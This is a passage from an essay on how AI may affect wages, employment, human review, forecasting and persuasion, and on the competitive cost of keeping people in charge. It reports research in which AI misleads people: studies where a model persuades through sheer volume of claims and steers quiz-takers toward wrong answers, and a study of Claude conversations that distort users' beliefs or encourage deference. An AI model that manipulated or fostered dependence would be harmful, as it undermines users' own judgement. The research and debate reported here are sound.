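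*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people "will indeed be missed", because growth depends on the cost of having people verify what AI produces. People would set the aims, check the results and accept liability when something went wrong, which is a far more central role than plumbing. But the argument holds only if people must still do the verification once AI can do everything else, and firms would have an obvious reason to hand most of the checking to AI if they could.

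### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh explain why wages could rise for decades and then fall. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. As technology improves, machines can do more of these tasks, while people still have to do the rest. The economy needs some of every task, so a shortage of one holds back the others.

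In a rough version, the economy needs equal amounts of 100 tasks, and it has 100 workers and machines that each do as much as one worker. Machines can do 90 of the tasks, and only people can do the other ten. If all 100 workers do those ten, each task gets ten units of work, and matching that on the other 90 takes 900 machines. With more than 900 machines, human work is scarce and wages are high. With only 400, there is enough labour for just five units of each task, so the human tasks need fifty workers and the other fifty compete with machines. Because any worker can take any job, all 100 then earn what a machine earns.

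Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. When machines can do 99 of the 100 tasks, it takes 9,900 machines to keep human work scarce, but no number is enough once they can do all 100. A simplified version of this race produces the early wage collapse in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Whether human work keeps its value in the long run depends mostly on whether there is a limit to how hard tasks can get. If there are always enough harder tasks that machines cannot yet do, wages can rise forever. If there is a hardest task, machines eventually learn to do it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh give the finite computing capacity of human brains as a reason to expect a limit. They also note that society could decide never to automate some tasks.

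They ran four simulations. When automation took over a steady fraction of tasks in each period, output and wages both grew at about the rate rich countries have had for a century. In the two simulations where machines could do every task within 20 years or within five, growth was about ten times as fast, but wages collapsed. In the fourth, a burst of automation was followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapsed and then recovered once investment caught up, though some people might have to live on their savings until then.

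Korinek and Suh's findings contradict Restrepo's less than their much gloomier tone suggests. The wage collapse they describe is a fall from a peak, reached when a few difficult tasks had made human work very scarce. Wages also drop suddenly in one version of Restrepo's model, when AI learns the last task that a group of workers had to themselves. His claim that workers as a group end up no worse off compares the end of the process with its beginning. It leaves out the peak in between, which would probably matter more to a 50-year-old with a mortgage.

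How sudden the drop is depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate each kind of work gradually, as it becomes affordable, which gives people time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a job, the job can disappear as soon as somebody finds out. Thompson and his co-authors think cost could delay automation for a long time. They cite an estimate that, for some tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate dates from 2024 and covers only vision, so it is weak evidence about AI that can do most mental work.

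### Services that need a person

Customers pay for some services largely because a person performs them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. A machine that ran a marathon in an hour would not replace the runners, because spectators care about human effort and achievement. If enough spending goes to services like this, AI cannot do all valuable work in the sense Restrepo's argument requires, however capable it is.

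Restrepo doubts that the human touch will protect many jobs. He asks whether people would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, never got tired, knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. He also asks whether a parent would deny a sick child the best available diagnosis because a machine had made it. The diagnosis example is persuasive, because parents care more about getting the right diagnosis than about talking to a doctor. His argument is weaker for therapy, where a client may want somebody to understand her and not only to say what an understanding person would say, and it hardly applies to athletes.

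A preference for people would have to be widespread to support wages across the economy. If people always spent a fifth of their income on services they wanted from a person, and the economy grew tenfold from 100 to 1,000, those services would bring in 200. That is more than three times the 60 that American workers earn today for every 100 the economy produces. The labour share would stay at 20 per cent however rich people became. If people instead bought a fixed number of concerts and haircuts and spent the rest on things made by AI, the share would fall towards zero. Experiments on whether customers prefer human providers are relevant, but most do not measure what people would buy if they were ten times as rich.

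Thompson and colleagues point out that as people get richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment, where having a human provider has often mattered. Some people may also want to do satisfying work for its own sake, and full automation would make that harder. Korinek and Suh found that wages could keep growing after full automation became possible if society kept enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people.

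These jobs differ greatly in how much they would keep society centred on people, because some involve far more important decisions than others. A judge decides whether a company may demolish somebody's home, while a waiter in a restaurant that advertises human service decides little beyond where customers sit, even if he earns more than the judge.

### Whether the labour share would fall to nothing

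Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to capital to approach 100 per cent once robots and computers can do everything. Their argument depends on robots staying useful as more are built. Until now, a shortage of workers has made each additional machine less useful than the last. Robots that can build, run and repair other robots would remove that shortage, so investors could keep adding them without lowering the return much.

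Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share falls to zero only in the extreme case where people and machines are perfect substitutes or capital grows without limit. He doubts that capital would, because savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year after allowing for equipment that wears out or goes out of date, which happens faster when AI progresses rapidly. A $100 chip that loses half its value in a year has to earn about $54 in that year to cover the loss and return 4 per cent. If returns fell below what savers want, investment would only replace old equipment, and capital's share might stop rising at 60, 70 or 80 per cent.

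In the two-input model with an elasticity of 2, if AI stopped growing at 4 instead of 100, the wage would be 3 and labour would keep a third of all income. So Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone would not take labour's share to zero. But he goes too far in saying perfect substitution would make labour worthless, because in the model the wage then stays at 1 and only labour's share falls as AI grows. Trammell and Patel could also answer that they expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 per cent. If so, chips could lose their value quickly and still be a good investment. Nobody can yet know how quickly the return would fall, so a labour share of 25 per cent is as hard to rule out as one near zero.

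The effect on poor countries is easier to predict. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the poorest countries' large supply of underused labour, which becomes much more productive when a country imports modern equipment and methods. If machines can run without workers, a large population is no longer a reason to build a factory in a poor country. A country's relative income would then depend mostly on how much capital its people already owned.

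Trammell and Patel still think democracy could survive even if human labour lost its value. They suggest that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, as well as because they are needed to produce them, and AI may spread the ability to destroy more widely. They compare the problem to exercise, which people had to start getting at the gym when physical work disappeared. But a gym doesn't harm the people who don't use it, and it is hard to see how spreading the ability to destroy could give people a say in politics without also making them much less safe.

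### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on AI and employment comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to follow the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly affect.

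The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

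The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or be dismissed. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in some of these occupations. The researchers also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This difference between displacement and augmentation helps explain why some economists want policies that encourage firms to choose augmentation.

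The timing points to AI, but there are other possible causes. Fortune (2026) reports that when the team published its first results in 2025, economists at Google blamed rising interest rates. The later data do not support that explanation very well. Occupations exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than jobs such as construction, and allowing for this sensitivity left the estimate almost unchanged.

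Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Firms may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to train them, and many jobs people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson's team used the same measure, the most exposed occupations still did about 15 percentage points worse than the least exposed, compared with 18 without it. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the ADP records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They think the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson's team also defined junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority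 of the role.

Controlling for education weakens the result most, halving the difference to about 9 points, which is only marginally significant. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at the written, formal knowledge that a degree provides, in which case controlling for education also removes part of the effect of AI. The data cannot separate these explanations.

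There are two other reasons for caution. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, although they have since fallen well below their 2018 and 2019 levels. The effect also looks much smaller in national data. For 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind by about 13 percentage points in the ADP records but by only 2 in the government's American Community Survey, with a margin of error that included zero. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for an effect of ChatGPT, which appeared in the last weeks of that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

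Even if AI did cause the fall in junior hiring, stable jobs for experienced workers today are little guide to their prospects once AI is much more capable. In Korinek and Suh's model, human work can be scarce and well paid both at the start of a long rise in wages and shortly before wages collapse. The reason for the stability is more informative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, but complements the tacit knowledge they pick up through practice. If so, experienced workers are safe for as long as AI cannot learn what they know. They also learned much of it in the kind of junior jobs that firms are now filling less often. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but may not notice the resulting shortage of senior workers for ten years.

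## Whether human judgement still adds anything

Employers have reason to pay for an experienced worker's judgement only while it leads to better decisions than an AI system would make alone. If it doesn't, the law or her customers may still require a person in the role, but her approval will be a formality.

### When a reviewer helps

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 950 right, and a reviewer checks every decision and can reverse it. She reverses 30 of the 50 wrong decisions, but also 38 (4 per cent) of the 950 right ones. That leaves 942 right, eight fewer than the AI would have got alone, even though she caught most of its mistakes and rarely reversed a correct decision.

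If the AI is right with probability p, and the reviewer reverses a share c of its errors and a share s of its correct answers, their joint accuracy is:

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

Review therefore raises accuracy only if c/s is greater than p/(1 − p). If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, and if it is right 99 per cent of the time, more than 99 times as likely. The table compares her with a more careful colleague.

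| AI alone | Reviewer who reverses 60% of errors and 4% of correct answers | Reviewer who reverses 80% of errors and 2% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.8% | 94.4% |
| 95% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| 99% | 95.6% | 97.8% |

Both reviewers greatly help the weakest system but make the strongest one worse, even if the reviewers' own skill does not decline.

Being good at judging claims is not enough either. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 90 per cent right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree on 140 of the 1,000 claims. The AI will be right on 95 of those and she will be right on 45, so if she knows only that they disagree, she should defer to the AI. To improve on the AI, she has to know something it doesn't, such as what the claimant told her on the phone, and she has to be able to tell when this makes the AI's answer wrong. Even then, she may not need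 to make the decision herself. If she can type the claimant's account into the system and the AI gives it the right weight, she has supplied evidence but the AI still makes the decision.

The first reviewer removes 30 errors and adds 38, but she still helps if the errors she removes are, on average, at least 1.3 times as harmful as the ones she adds. She could also review only the claims the AI marks as doubtful. If it marks 100, including 40 of its 50 errors, she will correct 24 errors and spoil two or three good decisions, which raises accuracy to about 97 per cent. This works only if the AI can recognise its doubtful cases, and it leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected.

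### What happened in chess

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer, and for some years afterwards a person with a chess program could beat a person or a program alone. In 2005 two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament against a field that included grandmasters with programs of their own. They understood chess far less well than the grandmasters, but they were very good at judging which of their programs to trust in a given position.

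Their win became a favourite argument for human-machine teams. But the programs kept improving, and people could spot a program's mistakes in fewer and fewer positions. Eventually, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, the best policy was to play whatever the program suggested.

Other kinds of work may take much longer to follow, or may never follow, because their results appear more slowly. An insurer may wait years to learn whether it should have paid a claim. However, if people and machines do best together for a period, that is only weak evidence that they always will.

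### People deciding with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did better when people were stronger at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Tasks that involved creating something showed gains, though far fewer experiments tested these.

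The AI systems in those experiments are now very old, so the averages are little guide to how current ones would perform. The more important finding is that whether people help depends on whether they or the AI are better at the task. If this still holds, every improvement in AI means that people make some decisions worse that they used to make better.

The reviewer in the insurance example interferes too much, but real reviewers often interfere too little because of automation bias. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, and a simulated emergency in which students followed a robot away from the fire exit. A reviewer who never overrules the AI does not improve its accuracy.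 Reviewers are more likely to interfere too little when AI speeds up the work they have to check. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, and if AI triples the number of changes, each one gets a third of the attention unless Amazon finds more senior engineers.

In February 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave the name "cognitive surrender" to adopting an AI's judgement without thinking the matter through. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all. They gave people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, offered them an AI assistant, and secretly controlled whether its answers were correct. In the first experiment, people who had the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers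 were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each one improved scores but did not remove the pattern.

Surrender can still be a sensible policy. If those two effects carried over to an assistant that was right 95 per cent of the time, people would score about 23 points higher with it than without it. That is excellent for someone who wants good answers, but no use to an organisation relying on that person to catch the other 5 per cent. Many participants did not check the answers to these puzzles, although anyone can do so in a minute or so. Reviewers have much more reason to skip checking a long legal argument or a credit model, because it takes far longer.

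### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if those people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People had taken the top two places in the spring Cup. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post written during the summer contest, reported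 that Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 15 per cent chance of winning it.

The result does not refute the prediction. People enter the Cup as individuals and are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and with about fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot. Many entrants also hardly take part. In the spring, a fairly plain system built on a Claude model ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also ranked 33rd against just the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

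Metaculus, which runs the Cup, has run a better test. Between January and April 2026 it gave the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and to leading AI systems, then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. The AI team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above, so it is unclear which team was better. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team had been 20 points behind. In the 2026 test the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, though many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals also outscored every individual AI system. The questions covered business, science and sport as well as politics, so even this test was not purely about geopolitical forecasting.

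In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another test called ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024 and that everything since is statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has an obvious interest, but it is right about this test, and Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mentioned teams. Its claim that Metaculus's professionals lead AI by a large margin was less convincing, because that margin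 had nearly gone by spring.

Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly repeat the betting-market prices they can see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat the market price, though the superforecasters' median and the best AI system came close. Both may therefore be near the limit of what anyone can forecast, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or near the limit of what this benchmark can detect.

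*AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the forecasting prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. It has not been falsified yet, because the prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform a team of professionals, and so far AI has only drawn level with one. But the AI team made up almost 19 points in about a year, and the prediction will hold only if that progress stops roughly where it is now. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

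AI forecasts that are only as good as people's could still change who decides, because they cost much less. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the new forecasting company FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and charges a few dollars. Managers can now get forecasts for decisions that nobody would have taken to a panel of human forecasters. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that another forecasting startup, Mantic, supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government.

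The chief executive who always takes an AI's advice on acquisitions, however, most needs to know what will happen if her company buys its rival. AI forecasting is least proven on conditional questions like this. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute's experts think AI has improved but is still behind the best superforecasters. The Cup's questions also all resolve within about four months, much sooner than anyone could judge an acquisition.

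Experience may not protect experienced workers for long. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen says he used to think AI would struggle because it lacks the tacit knowledge people get from living. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take them too long. AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it has less need to rely on judgement. He still finds it overconfident at times and prone to missing connections. If he is right, some of the tacit knowledge that seems to protect experienced workers is a substitute for analysis that AI can do.

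### Persuasion

The other prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on trained people, from nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

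The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then studied the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in these experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

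AI lost its whole advantage in persuasion when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a human debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims in each conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of its claims were false.

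In a separate experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers whose firm had collected money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the fundraisers raised it by about 7p, compared with a group that had chatted about something else.

These persuaders were trained, but the experiments do not test self-interest very well. People lose nothing by changing their opinion on a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people give to charity anyway. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It recruited 1,242 Americans, some of whom took a quiz with a bonus for the most accurate. A human or AI partner tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one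 on others. An older Claude model was better than the human partners at both, and it lowered people's earnings when it steered them wrong. But the human partners were ordinary online participants hoping for a £10 bonus, so neither study compared AI with trained persuaders at getting people to act against their own interests. The prediction has technically survived, though it looks weaker than the one about forecasting.

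Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects faded. When they contacted people again, usually about ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This is somewhat reassuring about elections that are months away, but not about approvals, because someone who signs a contract because of a persuasive summary has still signed it even if she later changes her mind.

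The findings are a particular problem for reviewers who judge an AI's decision by reading its explanation. Adding claims to an explanation makes it more convincing, whether or not they are true, so a reviewer can become more confident without getting better at telling when the AI is wrong. Short explanations delivered slowly would help, and so would checking a few claims against an independent source, but both take some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

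### Losing the ability to check

A reviewer who can catch an AI's mistakes today may lose that ability because she stops practising. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel during examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

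The study covered 1,443 examinations, and the fall was statistically significant. But the study did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, and the clinics also became busier. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may still have had the skill but looked less carefully because they were used to AI detecting growths too. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the risk to patients from missed growths would be much the same.

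Losing a skill does not always matter. *Who's in Charge?* does not count it as disempowerment that people can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The doctors' case is different because they need the same skill to notice when the AI has missed something. Airlines have dealt with a similar problem by training pilots in how the automatic systems fail and encouraging them to fly by hand occasionally. A hospital could preserve its doctors' skill by scheduling some examinations without AI, but if the AI is better than the doctors, some patients would get a worse examination.

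The incentive to learn may weaken as well. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model people whose efforts to solve their own problems also add a little to what everybody knows. A doctor who spends an evening working out what caused an unusual rash helps her patient, and may also write the case up for other doctors. If an AI diagnoses the rash immediately, she saves the evening, but nobody writes up the case. Each doctor's choice to use the AI is reasonable, because the write-up would mostly have benefited others.

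In the model, AI advice improves decisions at first. But if the advice becomes accurate enough, and people cut back their own efforts sharply enough in response, shared knowledge eventually shrinks to nothing. People can then end up worse off than with less accurate AI. This result is theoretical, with no estimate of how likely it is, and it depends on people being the source of new shared knowledge. AI systems that did original research and published it would weaken the argument considerably, though they would not restore people's ability to check that research.

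### Facts and goals

All these comparisons use questions that have a right answer. An oil price either reaches a certain level or it doesn't, and a growth is either there or not. But a cancer patient may have to decide whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects of a drug. An AI could be much better than her at estimating the extra time and the side effects, and it might even predict her choice. But its prediction is correct only if it matches what she wants, so she has something to add even if the AI knows far more about medicine.

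Tasks that look factual often involve judgements about goals. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, who helps run a technology company, describes a recruiter who makes the final choice from an AI's shortlist. If the AI ranked candidates by how long they were likely to stay, the ranking already put loyalty ahead of originality, and the recruiter may never see the people she would have preferred. Bader recommends that companies record what an AI system ranked, filtered and set as the default, and who approved the result. The recruiter's employer could then at least find out which goal the shortlist had served.

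People also hand over judgements about goals directly. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by Anthropic staff and outside researchers, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

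Some users asked the AI to write every message to a romantic partner, emojis included, and to decide how many hours to wait before sending it. Others addressed it as "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. A few who had sent messages it wrote later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. A company that trains its models to win approval could therefore encourage this kind of deference without intending to.

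Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. They mostly measured the risk of harm because they could not see what users did next. They do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since an adult can choose to follow somebody else's advice. They care whether the result fits the person's own values, which is hard to tell from one conversation.

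People may also need practice to form settled values. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people do not start with a complete set of values that AI can read and serve. They discover what matters to them by noticing that something is wrong, finding words for it, committing themselves without knowing how it will turn out, and making promises to other people. If AI writes a letter of complaint for someone, she may never work out exactly what she was complaining about. Rousse's argument is philosophical and he offers no measurements, and some people surely find it easier to discover what they think by correcting a draft. But if he is even partly right, leaving facts to AI and goals to people is a less stable plan than it sounds, because people form many of their goals while dealing with the facts.

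### Who decides inside the AI laboratories

AI laboratories share more of their work with AI than most organisations do, so they are a good place to see what people still contribute. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic reported the figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also does not show how often a supervisor changed what Claude was going to do, or whether the change was an improvement.

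The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It says the system works under human direction and that people still set the company's research priorities. These claims are self-reported too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. This suggests that people were adding something, though the figure leaves out failed tasks. The agents completed a large minority of the successful tasks without help.

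There is less independent evidence, and it is less favourable to AI. It comes from the two tests by Narayanan's team on unpublished research problems, which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run with an OpenAI model on one of the problems had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to please. Still, we would expect such results if AI had become good at carrying out research before it became good at judging whether the research was useful.

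Setting priorities combines both kinds of judgement. A research director who decides that her laboratory should work on medicine before advertising is choosing a goal. When she chooses between two medical projects because one is more likely to succeed, she is making a forecast, and an AI may make it better. If AI also wrote both proposals, ran the pilot studies and summarised the results, she is in much the same position as the recruiter with the shortlist. The company can truthfully say that people set its priorities even if she has followed every AI recommendation all year.

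A laboratory could measure how much her judgement adds by recording the AI's recommendations before she sees them, then carrying out a random sample of the projects she rejected against its advice. If those projects did better than the ones she chose instead, her overrides would be making the research worse, as the reviewer's did with the insurance claims. If they did worse, the laboratory would have good evidence for leaving the choice with her, at least until a new model was released.

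## Whether competition punishes those who keep people in charge

A laboratory that did not want an AI system to choose what it built next might let its research director keep the final say, even after learning that her overrides made the research slightly worse. It would then fall a little behind a rival that let the AI choose. A firm's or state's control cost is the speed, money or power it gives up to keep people in charge. If this cost is small, people can go on deciding for as long as they want to, but if it is large, organisations that keep people in charge may fall so far behind that their people's decisions hardly matter.

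### Two teams

One of Kulveit's co-authors argued with Ryan Greenblatt, in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, about how much of a disadvantage it is to keep people in charge. He imagined two teams of people and AI systems competing for power. Both start with people in charge, and whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same thing, provided its people are sure to stay in charge. He predicted that A would survive but its people would no longer be in power. A's AI can choose any plan, while B's must choose one that keeps people in charge, so B can at best match A.

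Greenblatt thought this was a reasonable model but asked why only one team could survive, since a team that ends the week slightly weaker is usually still there the week after. He would also change B's instruction so that B's AI makes B's people as powerful as it can on average and accepts some risk, because being sure of staying in charge is a very demanding condition. If B's AI is aligned, the strategy-stealing assumption then applies, so it can do whatever A's AI does and still leave B's people to decide what the resources are eventually for. B therefore loses almost nothing and has nearly an even chance of winning.

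But Greenblatt is happy for AI to make the everyday decisions. He cares about who gets to spend the profits in the end. B's people could win in his sense and still live in an AI-centred society, with a few of them keeping control as owners. His opponent's argument is stronger against anyone who wants people to keep making most of the decisions themselves, because then the team has to wait for them.

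Keeping people in charge is also a bigger competitive disadvantage if nobody yet knows how to make the AI trustworthy. For this case Greenblatt imagined two AI companies, A and B, in a race where the winner takes everything. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If keeping control doesn't slow B down, it wins half the time. Now suppose B spends a month on safety work that A skips. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range, so its chance falls to 1/3. Greenblatt assumed the work would succeed half the time, so B wins with its people still in control in 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6 of cases, a third of its original chance.

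In general, if B delays d months for work that succeeds with probability s, its chance of winning is s(3 − d)/6. Two months of work would be no better than one, even if the second month made success certain, and after a delay of three months B could never win.

Although these odds look bad for B, skipping the work would be worse for people who care about control, because they would win half the time with an AI they had no good reason to trust. The month is a waste only for someone who wants the company to win and doesn't care what happens to the people running it.

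### Paying once or for ever

Greenblatt thought the two of them disagreed mainly about whether this disadvantage to B is one-time or ongoing. He thinks that after a period of hard work, B might have AI systems that themselves try to keep people in power and make their successors trustworthy. They might fail with a successor, but he thinks that would lower B's odds once more rather than handicap B permanently.

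His opponent expects the cost to recur. Even if an AI is aligned, people cannot know that without strong evidence, which he expects to remain very expensive, so those who decide that their AI seems fine and release it without that evidence will win. An AI might also truthfully offer to build a successor that will win the race but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. A team that accepts one such offer will probably be all right. If it has to accept ten in a row to keep up with its rivals, and the risks are independent, the chance that all ten successors are aligned is about 35 per cent.

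The difference between a one-off delay and slower growth matters more the longer the competition lasts. Suppose teams A and B start with equal power, and each team's power grows by 10 per cent a month. If keeping people in charge delays B by one month, after which it keeps pace, A will always be 10 per cent more powerful. B can tolerate that unless the winner takes everything. If it instead holds B's growth to 9 per cent a month, A will be 12 per cent more powerful after a year and three times as powerful after ten years.

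### What a supervisor costs

Another participant in the discussion gave an example. One company spends $10,000 a month on a person, who earns $5,000, and five AI workers, which cost $1,000 each. Its rival spends $10,000 a month on ten AI workers. If a person and an AI worker produce the same amount, the first company gets the output of six workers and the rival gets the output of ten. Investors back the rival, which cuts its prices until the first company goes bankrupt.

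Greenblatt did not dispute that everybody might soon be out of work. But the person in this example is employed to produce things, and employing someone only to be in charge would add proportionally much less to a company's costs. A company with 1,000 AI workers and one human director on the same salary would spend $1,005,000 a month, half a per cent more than a rival that spent $1,000,000 on the AI workers alone.

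But she can check only a small share of the AI workers' decisions. Suppose each AI worker makes 20 decisions a day that she might want to reverse, and each decision takes two minutes to check. In an eight-hour day she can check 240 of the 20,000. To check them all, the company would need 84 people, who would add 42 per cent to its costs. Having a person with formal authority therefore costs almost nothing, but the cost rises with the number of decisions that people check. The hospital that let an AI agent order its supplies kept that number low by limiting what the agent could buy and auditing a sample every quarter.

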